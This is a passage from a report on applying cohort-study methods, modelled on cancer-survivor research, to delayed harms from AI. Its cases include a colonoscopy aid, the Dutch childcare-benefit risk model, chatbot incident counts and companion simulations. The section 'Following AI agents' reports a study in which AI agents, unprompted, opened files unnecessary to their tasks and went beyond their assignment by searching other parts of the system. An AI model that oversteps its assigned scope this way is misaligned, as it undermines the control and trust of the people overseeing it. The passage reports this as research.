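- Cancer registry entries for the patients, with the date of diagnosis and the part of the bowel affected.
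- Deaths, moves abroad and later colonoscopies, so that researchers know how long each patient was at risk and whether another doctor had a chance to find the growth.

Norway already has some of this. It has a national cancer registry and a colonoscopy registry, Gastronet, which uses a number linked to the patient, doctor and centre. Gastronet does not need patients' consent, but they can opt out. The Polish study used no identifying information, so researchers would have to trace its patients through the centres' own files. Those patients had their colonoscopies almost five years ago, long enough for some missed growths to have become cancers.

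Researchers could compare an exposed doctor's later patients with the same doctor's earlier patients, and with unexposed doctors' patients from the same years. They would need very large groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer within five years of a colonoscopy, and that deskilling raises this to 6. The 648 later patients in the Polish study would then have less than one extra cancer between them. Researchers would need about 86,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need many more than 19 doctors, since one unusually careless doctor could affect the results for hundreds of patients.

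Even then, it would be hard to say why a particular patient developed cancer. The doctor may have missed an adenoma or removed one incompletely, or a new adenoma may have grown quickly after the examination. If hospitals kept the videos, experts could check whether a growth was visible where the cancer later appeared, much as physicists reconstructed the radiation dose at the site of a survivor's tumour.

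Hospitals can look for deskilling without waiting for cancers to appear. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track each doctor's performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. This would reveal a decline while there was still time to retrain the doctor and perhaps re-examine some patients. If the AI does prevent cancers, though, patients examined during that practice will lose that benefit.

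## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model and its effects on families

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed thousands of parents' childcare benefits and treated many of the parents as fraudsters. For part of that time, a machine-learning model helped choose which claims officials checked. Of the AI cases in this report, this one has the records most similar to those used in survivor studies. The government held files on the families, and researchers can use Dutch national registers to follow people for decades without questionnaires. But the files lack much of the information researchers would need to measure how much harm the model did.

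### What the model did

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and checks many claims later, so a family can spend the money long before learning that it must be repaid. The tax authority introduced the risk model in 2013 to find mistakes before it paid, which was supposed to spare parents large repayments. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked.

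Staff trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with these examples using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1. Every month, officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see which indicators had produced the scores. A check could hold up the payment, and the family usually had to send in documents. A high score was not evidence of fraud, because people make innocent mistakes, such as misjudging next year's income.

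One indicator in the risk model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority says it used this indicator from 2013, and its use is documented from March 2016 to October 2018. Staff removed it because it no longer improved the predictions. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later concluded that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that removing nationality from a model doesn't necessarily remove its influence, since a postcode can act as a proxy for it.

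### How a check became a debt

The model selected applications for checking, but officials decided what was wrong with them, and the repayment rules determined the size of the debt. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), summarises these rules, citing a parliamentary committee's report from 2020. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit if they found any fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 in benefit and failed to pay €200 of her own share would owe the full €10,000. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused that parent a suitable payment plan.

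Until mid-2016, officials could stop payments before assessing the claim. According to *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the government-appointed Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's report on children removed from affected families, officials also treated even small administrative mistakes by parents or childcare providers as proof of fraud.

Some families came under suspicion without the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to look for organised fraud. Its investigations began with a report of possible fraud and mostly focused on childcare organisations, so a parent could become a suspect because of the agency that looked after her child. In two investigations, officials requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality. Under an approach the tax authority called "80/20", officials treated parents as a group, which exposed innocent parents to intensive checks.

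### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its research, calls the model a small but important part of the childcare benefits scandal. This fits the evidence better than Amnesty's announcement of the same research, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which blames the system for false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents.

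At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 from 2013 through 2018. By July 2022 the government had recognised more than 25,000 affected parents. Even if every selected application had come from a different family and led to a wrongful demand, the model would account for less than a third of these parents. The model may have selected more applications than this, because the tax authority also said it checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8.

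The dates also suggest that the model played a limited role. CBS had data on 4,885 affected parents whose files officials had fully reviewed and whose first wrongful correction came between 2012 and 2018. For 1,095 of them, it came in 2012, before the model existed. The yearly number fell from 890 in 2015 to 270 in 2018. The model was still running in 2018, but the tax authority had changed its repayment policy around 2016, which CBS thinks probably contributed to the fall.

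The nationality indicator also cannot explain the whole ethnic pattern. People with roots in the Dutch Caribbean made up 11% of affected parents but only 1% of other benefit recipients. They are normally Dutch citizens, and the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, including people with a second nationality. Something else, such as other indicators or officials' suspicions, must have contributed to that gap.

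The model still did harm if it sent even a few hundred families into a process where a missing signature could cost them a year's benefit. Nobody can identify those families from CBS's data, because the data show who was affected but not whether the model, a fraud team or a routine check selected them. A cancer patient's file, by contrast, lists each drug and radiation dose separately. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, concluding that they had been blind to people and to the law.

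### Following the families through the registers

CBS studied whether affected families became more likely to face a child-protection measure. This is a court order that either puts a child under supervision, while the parents remain responsible, or ends the parents' authority and appoints a guardian. Removing a child from home is different, and CBS did not have the data to study it separately.

CBS began with the government's list of recognised parents. Officials had fully reviewed the files of only about 7,500 of them, and only those files had a date for the first wrongful correction, which CBS needed to distinguish events before the correction from events after it. The child-protection data ran from 2011 to 2021, and CBS wanted three years of follow-up, so it kept parents whose first wrongful correction was between 2012 and 2018. It then dropped those who had received no childcare benefit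 in the year of the correction or the five years before, because it could not find suitable comparisons for them. That left 4,100 parents.

The first comparison group was 1.26 million people who had received the benefit in the same years but were not on the list. The two groups were very different even before the tax authority made its mistake. Among affected parents, 44% had a household income in the lowest fifth nationally, compared with 11% of the comparison group. About half of affected parents were lone parents, and 53% had their first child before the age of 25, compared with 12% of the comparison group. Lone parents on low incomes have a higher risk of a child-protection measure regardless of what the tax authority does.

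To deal with this, CBS matched each affected parent with one unaffected parent from the large group. The two had the same country of origin and number of children, and entered the study in the same year. They also had similar estimated chances of becoming affected, given their income, education, household type, use of mental health care and other characteristics. After matching, the groups did not differ significantly on any of these characteristics.

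| | Affected families | Matched families | All other benefit families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,100 | 4,100 | 1,259,825 |
| Child-protection measure in the year before | about 3% | about 3% | under 1% |
| Child-protection measure in the three years after | about 4% | about 4% | about 1% |

Affected families were about four times as likely as other benefit families to have a child protection measure. Inspectie JenV (2023), the Dutch justice inspectorate, gives the same figure. Affected families were about as likely as matched families to have a measure (relative risk about 1). Most of the fourfold difference existed before the wrongful decisions. CBS also found no sign of an effect when it looked separately at low-income families, lone parents and people with a migration background.

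### How far the null result goes

In its heading for this result, CBS first stated that being affected "does not increase" the chance of a child-protection measure. In January 2023 it kept the findings but changed the heading to state that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. It made similar changes to two headings in its news release, and the inspectorate adopted the new wording, as Inspectie JenV explains.

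In a parliamentary debate on the *Tijdelijke wet uitwisseling persoonsgegevens UHP KOT*, a temporary law on sharing the families' data, one speaker complained that CBS had had to withdraw a conclusion and that two professors named by the minister had no access to the data. CBS (2023) argued that existing law already allowed statistical research on its data, as long as the results could not identify anyone.

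The critics were right about the wording. In CBS's before-and-after comparison, the rate of child-protection measures rose by about 0.1 percentage points more among affected families than among matched families, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +1.3 points. At the upper end, the scandal would have raised the number of affected families with a measure by about a third. That would be more than 300 additional families if the same increase applied to all 25,000 recognised parents. The study is good evidence against a doubling of the risk, but it can't exclude harm to hundreds of families.

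The CBS study may also have underestimated the effect. CBS knew who was affected but not how much each person had lost, so it had to treat a wrongful demand for €1,500 the same as one for €50,000. If only the largest debts broke families apart, averaging across everyone affected would hide that effect.

The list of affected parents is another weak point, because people had to come forward to get on it. Affected parents who never did could have ended up in the comparison group. The list may also include parents who were not affected. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to, though Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible, rejected that account. Both kinds of error would make the two groups look more alike than they were, but CBS's use of fully reviewed files should have reduced the second.

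The start date matters most for the matching. CBS used the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's system as the best date available, but in January 2025 it said, in an annex to the report by Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, that no reliable start date existed. If a family's trouble began before the recorded date, its low income or unpaid health insurance might already have been a result of the scandal. CBS would then have matched it with a family that was equally badly off for other reasons, and the comparison would have left out part of the harm.

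### Families who already differed

Even with a perfect start date, researchers would still have to separate the effect of being selected from the reasons for selection. The model was meant to select applications likely to contain mistakes, and the circumstances that lead to mistakes can also lead to hardship. For example, a mother who separates from her partner may report the wrong household income because it changed halfway through the year, and she may also fall behind on the rent. If the model selects her application, her later debts could come from the separation, the repayment demand or both.

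This resembles the way chatbot users select themselves into use, except that software and officials selected the families. Matching has the same limit here, because the registers don't record a relationship that is starting to fail or a pile of unopened letters.

The model's ranking might offer a way around this problem by creating a natural experiment. If officials checked only the top 100 applications in a month, the families ranked 100th and 101st were probably very similar, but only the 100th was checked because of its score. Comparing ten families on each side of the cutoff every month for five years would give 600 in each group. Researchers could probably detect a large difference in debt, but they would have a good chance of detecting an increase in child-protection measures only if the rate roughly doubled. They would also need the scores of unchecked families. The tax authority did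 not document how it trained the model before March 2016, so the older scores may be hard to recover or interpret.

### What families told the committee

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen used interviews and case files and reached a much stronger conclusion than CBS. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had damaged family life so badly that a child was removed. Debt led to stress, lost jobs and conflict between parents. The committee thinks the removals would probably not have happened if someone had dealt with these effects sooner. It found that many families had been living quietly or managing their problems before the scandal.

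Interviews, unlike registers, can show how a debt broke up a particular family. But the committee was investigating removals that had already happened and had no comparison families, so it could not estimate how many would have happened anyway. Its findings conflict with the register study less than they seem to, because CBS's margin of error is wide enough to include hundreds of extra child-protection measures, and about 97% of affected families had no such measure in the year before their recorded start date.

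### Health, debt and the missing comparison group

Researchers know more about removals among affected families than they did in 2022, but they still lack suitable data on other families. CBS had earlier estimated removals by counting children who had both a child-protection measure and residential care. By that count, 1,675 children of affected parents had been placed outside the home since 2015, and 555 were still away from home at the end of 2021, according to GGZ Totaal, a Dutch mental health news site.

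The temporary law let the justice ministry link the tax authority's list with records from the courts and the Child Protection Board. Court systems recorded requests for removal but not the judges' decisions, so staff had to check some files by hand. They found 3,103 children and 1,878 parents. The ministry linked records only for affected families. When the committee asked CBS for data on the characteristics of affected families with and without a removal, CBS refused, mainly because it could not build a suitable comparison group without a reliable start date or equivalent removal records for unaffected families.

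The same problem has delayed research on health and debt. A CBS feasibility study on whether registers could show effects on finances, housing, care, family and work, published in March 2024, recommended using a comparison group for any such research. Less than a year later, CBS said it did not have the data to build one for the committee's research. Compensation records alone can't supply the missing data. The average payment was about €43,000 in 2022, but the flat minimum of €30,000 means a parent who lost €1,500 could receive as much as one who lost far more. A useful measure of dose would have to come from the original demands, with the amounts and dates of the money actually collected.

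### A harm that officials noticed late

The financial damage was immediate, but official recognition took well over a decade. CBS dates the problems to about 2004, and parents and campaign groups protested while they were happening. The national ombudsman called the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017. The affair received wide attention in the press and parliament in 2019, and in 2020 the government set up an organisation to compensate parents.

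This delay came from a lack of information, not from biological latency. Many families did not understand what was happening to them, and parents ashamed of being called fraudsters often hid their situation from their children. Outsiders also had trouble getting accurate information. In July 2017 the tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The tax authority's director of benefits acknowledged in April 2019 that this answer had been incomplete.

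Other harms took years to develop. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen describes young people who were removed from home as children and now have lasting mental health problems, unfinished education and badly damaged relationships with their parents. It expects their experiences to affect how they raise their own children. Researchers could use registers to follow some of these outcomes for decades, including education, income and use of mental health care. To find out how much the scandal contributed, though, they would need to know when each family's trouble began and how similar children fared without it.

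## Faster substitutes for decades of follow-up

A study that followed today's chatbot users for 20 years would report in 2046 on products that companies had replaced long before. Regulators and developers need some answer sooner. Researchers have turned to four quicker sources of evidence: incident reports, simulated users, cohorts of AI agents, and natural experiments.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect news reports of harm involving AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of these reports depends on how much people use a product, how often its use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If use triples, harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to cover each case, the count triples even though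 each use has become safer.

Their framework separates these by estimating harm and use for two periods and comparing the trends. They tried it on a narrow question: in how many conversations a year do chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, Americans who talk about suicidal thoughts or self-harm?

The databases were little help. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the number of harmful conversations they described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries that were not single incidents, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's data, after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, the count rose from one to four.

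They therefore built estimates from figures on chatbot use and from OpenAI's own data.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Total harm grew, but harm per conversation fell by almost half, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". After allowing for errors of a factor of about two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates, they found a 59% chance that "mitigating" was the right label, a 10% chance that harm per conversation was rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

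Even those odds may be too optimistic, because they depend so heavily on data from one company. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to both years and to every chatbot, so the threefold rise reflects only growth in the number of users. The figures for improvement in responses come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. Character.AI and similar services, which are popular with teenagers, may respond quite differently. A harmful response also doesn't necessarily injure the user, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations left someone worse off.

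Even with more reports, researchers still need to know how many people use a product. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, analysed 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts of mental health harms. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of cases. But by the figures Mengesha and colleagues used, ChatGPT had between about 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI services, so its share of the cases does not suggest that it is more dangerous than its rivals. About a third of the people had a previous mental illness. To calculate anything like a standardized incidence ratio, researchers would need to know how many similar users there were and how often such people fall ill anyway.

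Slow harms are especially likely to go uncounted. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that news databases favour sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic ones. A man gradually losing touch with his friends doesn't make the news the way a suicide after thousands of chatbot messages does. Ordinary online posts sometimes provide an earlier signal. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of the GPT-4o model and long before the subject attracted public attention. The rise was an early sign that people were using the product differently, but it didn't show that the product was harming them.

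### What companies have to report

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act places two duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, meaning the system's lifetime and not the user's. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

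- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

It is unclear whether either duty binds anyone in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, and Article 72 has the same date. A few days before that, an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amended list of dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives neither article a separate date, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still covers both. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they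 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor.

A model like the Dutch tax authority's would probably fall under the 2027 rules, since the Act's list covers decisions about public benefits. Recommendation feeds and companion chatbots are not on the list as such. A separate duty already in force covers some chatbots. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines as 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

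California's SB 53 also already applies, but is much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it covers only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It would not cover a chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier. It also does not require companies to publish their reports.

Reporting deadlines of days or weeks work when someone notices an incident and suspects the cause. A doctor treating a 35-year-old woman for breast cancer in 1985 had little reason to report the radiotherapy her patient had received at 13 as a possible cause. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes compulsory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary ones for lesser harms, because broad reporting requirements could overwhelm regulators with poor information.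 That is sensible for most purposes, but the reporting of many slow harms would then depend on volunteers, who may not recognise them.

### Simulated users

Researchers can use simulations to look for delayed harms before they happen to real people. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to play children, teenagers and young adults who talk to an AI companion every day for 30 simulated days. They tested six companion models on 24 kinds of risk, using three versions of each user with different levels of psychological vulnerability, for a total of 432 simulated relationships and 12,960 simulated days.

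Each day, one part of the software writes a scene. Another tracks the user's traits, such as separation anxiety, as numbers between 0 and 1 and turns them into an inner monologue. A language model reads the monologue and plays the user for up to seven turns of conversation. The software then changes each number by at most 0.2 and stores a summary of the day as a memory. A separate model scores the companion's behaviour from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

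Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety. They measured the share of relationships in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its score on the first day. This share fell until about day 20, then by only another 1.4 percentage points by day 30. They say a test must run for 140 turns (20 days of seven turns each) before its estimate of risk settles.

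The share would also fall if the companions' behaviour never changed. Suppose a companion scores 2, 3 or 4 at random each day. Every relationship meets the standard on the first day by definition, and two-thirds meet it on the second. The share then gradually settles near half, because nearly all relationships that began with a 4 fall below the standard, those that began with a 2 still meet it, and those that began with a 3 split roughly evenly. In the study, the share averaged 47% across the six models on day 30. Some companions may well have got worse, but this measure is weak evidence of it, and the figure of 140 turns may partly reflect how long an average takes to settle. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would test this more clearly.

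The scoring seems reasonable. Three experts independently rated 100 episodes, and the scoring model's ratings matched theirs fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But the experts were judging the companion's replies, so this match does not show that the simulated children behaved like real ones.

A simulated child has only the reactions that its designers and a language model give it. The researchers decided which traits could change and how fast. The child cannot get bored and go outside, or make a school friend who isn't in the script. GPT-4o simulated the youngest children and the young adults, Qwen-Max the older children, and Llama-4-Maverick the teenagers. The gap between early and later results was largest for teenagers, but that could be due to the use of Llama rather than anything about adolescence. Shen and colleagues describe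 the method as a way to probe safety, not as a representative picture of young people.

Simulation is most useful for learning how a companion behaves. In tests of whether companions kept appropriate boundaries around intimacy, all six models did worse with a simulated teenager who was moderately vulnerable and tested the limits subtly than with one who was obviously vulnerable. A developer could fix that before any real teenager used the product. The physicists who reconstructed survivors' radiation doses used a model of the body in a similar way. They could use it to work out how much radiation reached a child's breast, but researchers had to track the survivors to learn how many cancers followed.

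### Following AI agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply the cohort design to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. They patterned their study on the Nurses' Health Study, which began following American nurses in 1976. They gave the same 18 tasks to 200 agents built on nine language models and logged every action. They measured time in completed tasks because the models work at different speeds.

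The exposure was opening a file unnecessary for the task, and the outcome was going beyond the assignment, for example by searching other parts of the system. Nobody told the agents to do either. Once an agent had opened an unnecessary file, the odds that it would later go beyond the assignment in the same task were about twice as high (confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Agents opened unnecessary files in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later ones, but they went beyond the assignment at about the same rate throughout.

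This cohort has advantages that no human study can match. The record of exposure is complete, no agents dropped out, and researchers can repeat the study with a new model. Confounding remains possible, because whatever led an agent to open extra files may also have led it to search the system. Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the language model and the task, and they caution that agents in real use may behave differently.

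The data include no people. A nurse's stroke is itself a harm, but an agent's wandering through a computer system matters because of what it might do to someone else. The same design could show that a companion chatbot becomes more flattering as it stores more conversations, which would mean that users' exposure had changed. Researchers would still have to study the users to find out whether the change hurt them.

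### Bans, staged releases and withdrawals

Natural experiments do involve real people, and they can reduce the problem of selection into use. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to compare software developers in Italy with similar developers in France and Portugal, a method called difference-in-differences. If, say, output fell by 10% in Italy and 2% in France over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 8 percentage points.

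A ban only works as an experiment if people obey it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that its measure of Italian Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) concluded that output fell sharply but recovered within days as users found ways around the block. This would be a serious problem for a study of companion chatbots, because the most attached users would probably try hardest to regain access.

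Companies create similar opportunities when they release a product in stages. One petition website gave users in some countries an AI writing tool before users in others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the tool changed how petitions were written but did not improve their outcomes.

The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the event. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail. It compared forums where people ask for facts with forums where they seek support from others. Activity in the two kinds of forum was already diverging before ChatGPT's release, about as fast as the changes the study was trying to detect. A simple before-and-after comparison could have made that trend look like an effect of ChatGPT.

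The most relevant completed study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when companies change or withdraw AI companions. It identifies 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, using software to classify each post or comment for signs of distress. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

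Immediately after a typical event, the odds that a post or comment showed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it showed stress rose by 6%. The odds that it showed suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The reaction was stronger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. After these losses, the increase in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger than after other events (interval 10% to 91%). Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to save old conversations.

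These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary product change, because the study included an event only if users had lost access altogether or there was already evidence that it had upset people. The study also measured forums, not individuals. After a shutdown, angry users who rarely post may arrive and contented ones may leave, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mood had changed.

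Distress at losing a companion also does not show whether having one helped or harmed the user, because people feel worse for a while after quitting cigarettes as well as after losing a good friend. The trial that found less loneliness after two weeks without AI does not settle this either, because most participants used AI for productivity. Neither study can show how the same people would have fared after five years with or without a companion.

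Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late November 2025, which might serve as a natural experiment for a longer study. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 with users who were just over, since the two groups should be very similar. But someone aged 17 years and 11 months lost access for only a month. Comparing 15-year-olds with 18-year-olds would give a three-year difference in access, but teenagers of those ages differ in many other ways. A natural experiment also does not shorten latency. If losing or keeping an AI companion at 15 affects someone's relationships at 30, researchers will have to wait 15 years to see it, and they will need a record of who had access.

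### Measuring users for longer

Mitchell and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at Google, call for measuring how chatbot users change over the long term. They also want data that follow the same people's conversations over long periods, and training methods that account for users' long-term well-being as well as their preferences in the moment. They compare three ways of collecting the data.

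| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Can isolate the effect of one feature, such as flattery | Usually last only weeks; people drop out, or behave differently because they know someone is watching |
| Field studies of real conversations | Capture natural behaviour across many people and tasks | Cannot establish cause; companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Can test dangerous situations without exposing anyone | Become unrealistic over long periods; can repeat stereotypes; cannot reveal risks missing from the training data |

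Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a simulation might suggest that a new model encourages secrecy, a trial could test whether it does so with adults, and conversation records could show how often it happens in normal use. Studying those records would need the company's cooperation and strong privacy protection, because people tell chatbots things they would not agree to share with researchers.

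They also suggest estimating users' psychological state from what they write, so that companies could detect a problem as it develops. They warn that such estimates are rough, and that a person who never mentions distress may still feel it. An early marker is useful only if it predicts the later harm, and finding that out takes at least one long study. Long-term studies of patients tested this for the adenoma detection rate, but chatbots have not been in wide use long enough for anyone to test a marker of loneliness or dependence the same way.

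## Where the survivor method works and fails across the cases

The survivor studies had all five things a cohort study needs, including a list of exposed people and long follow-up, but each of the AI cases lacks at least one. The table compares the AI cases with the breast cancers that followed chest radiotherapy for Hodgkin lymphoma.

| | Breast cancer after radiotherapy | Recommendation feeds | Companion chatbots | Colonoscopy aid | Dutch risk model |
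|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the exposed | Hospital files | Company accounts; researchers recruit children and ask them | Company accounts; researchers recruit volunteers | Hospital records | Parents the government recognised as victims, but not the families the model selected |
| Dose record | Radiation dose at the site of the tumour | Children's estimates of their hours; app times for a few hundred | Users' estimates; message logs in one four-week trial | Whether the aid was on or off | None in the main study |
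| Comparison group | General population; survivors with other doses | Lighter users | Lighter users and non-users; random assignment in short trials | The same doctors at an earlier date | Matched families |
| Outcome | Cancer, checked against pathology reports | Symptoms and suicidal behaviour, from questionnaires | Loneliness and well-being, from questionnaires | Share of examinations that find an adenoma | Child-protection measures, from registers |
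| Size of effect | SIR of 75 in 1996 and 23 in 2014 | Relative risk of 1.3 for high depressive symptoms in heavy users | Well-being about 0.05 standard deviations lower after a year | Fall from 28% to 22% in Poland; no clear lasting fall in Norway or Japan | Relative risk of about 1 |
| Delay | About 20 years | Unknown; most results cover one to a few years | Unknown; most results cover a year or less | Months for missed adenomas, years for cancer | None for debt, years for some effects on children |
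| Who holds the data | Hospitals and researchers | Companies know what each child saw | Companies | Hospitals and health registries | Tax authority, courts and statistics office |

The colonoscopy aid is the closest match for the survivor method. The Polish study lacked a group of doctors without the aid, but hospitals could create one by installing the aid in stages. The Dutch case has good outcome data but a poor record of exposure. Feeds and chatbots have the weakest records of exposure, and their outcomes are also hard to measure.

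### Exposure without use

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient pollution is the amount in a city's air, while personal exposure is the amount one resident breathes in. Similarly, someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot has personal exposure to AI. Someone whose wait in an emergency department depends on an algorithm has ambient exposure, even if they have never used a chatbot.

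The Dutch families had only ambient exposure, as do patients whose doctors use a colonoscopy aid. A companion chatbot is mainly a personal exposure. A feed involves both, because a teenager chooses to open the app but not what the software ranks first. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that real cases do not always fit just one category.

Researchers would do better to study one narrow exposure at a time, and this matters most for the comparison group. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used AI chatbots and 49% that they did not. Many of the 49% probably still see AI-ranked posts or deal with companies that use AI to make decisions, since KFF, a US health policy organisation, describes use of and exposure to AI as "omnipresent" in most Americans' lives. They would therefore be a poor comparison group in a study of AI as a whole, but they could serve as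 one in a study of companion chatbots, because they have not had a simulated relationship.

One person's use can also affect other people. Parikh and colleagues give the example of ranking software that learns from everyone, so what one person watches changes what their friends see. Most cohort studies assume this doesn't happen, which was a safe assumption for radiotherapy because treating one patient didn't expose other patients to radiation.

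Comparing users with non-users is less reliable for companion chatbots. One in five Americans has interacted with AI designed to simulate a romantic partner, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). If some of them stop dating or going out, people who have never used such a product will have fewer people to meet. In a hypothetical town, 20% of residents are lonely before companion chatbots arrive, and loneliness then rises to 30% among users and 28% among everyone else. A cohort study comparing the two groups would find a relative risk of 1.07, even though loneliness among users had risen by half.

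### How mixed groups hide an effect

Parikh and colleagues also point out that AI products change between measurements and that a chatbot adapts to each user. People who all report "daily chatbot use" may therefore have had quite different exposures. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing help or companionship had slightly more. These associations were very small and do not establish cause, but a study that measured only frequency would have missed them.

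Mixing exposed and unexposed people in the same group makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose a harmful version of a chatbot doubles the risk of depression over some period from 10% to 20%. If half of the exposed group used a harmless version, the group's risk is 15% and the relative risk appears to be 1.5. If instead everyone in the exposed group used the harmful version, but so did 60% of the "unexposed" group, the unexposed group's risk is 16% and the relative risk appears to be 1.25.

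A smaller difference takes many more people to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The last row below combines the two errors and assumes that half of the misclassified "unexposed" people also used the harmless version.

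| Error in the groups | Risk in "exposed" | Risk in "unexposed" | Apparent relative risk | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 200 |
| Half of the exposed used a harmless version | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 700 |
| 60% of the unexposed were exposed | 20% | 16% | 1.25 | 1,400 |
| Both | 15% | 13% | 1.15 | 4,700 |

With both errors, researchers need more than 20 times as many people to detect the same harm. Recruiting more people would not correct the estimate. A very large study would produce a precise estimate of 1.15 for the relative risk, and readers might conclude that the product was nearly harmless.

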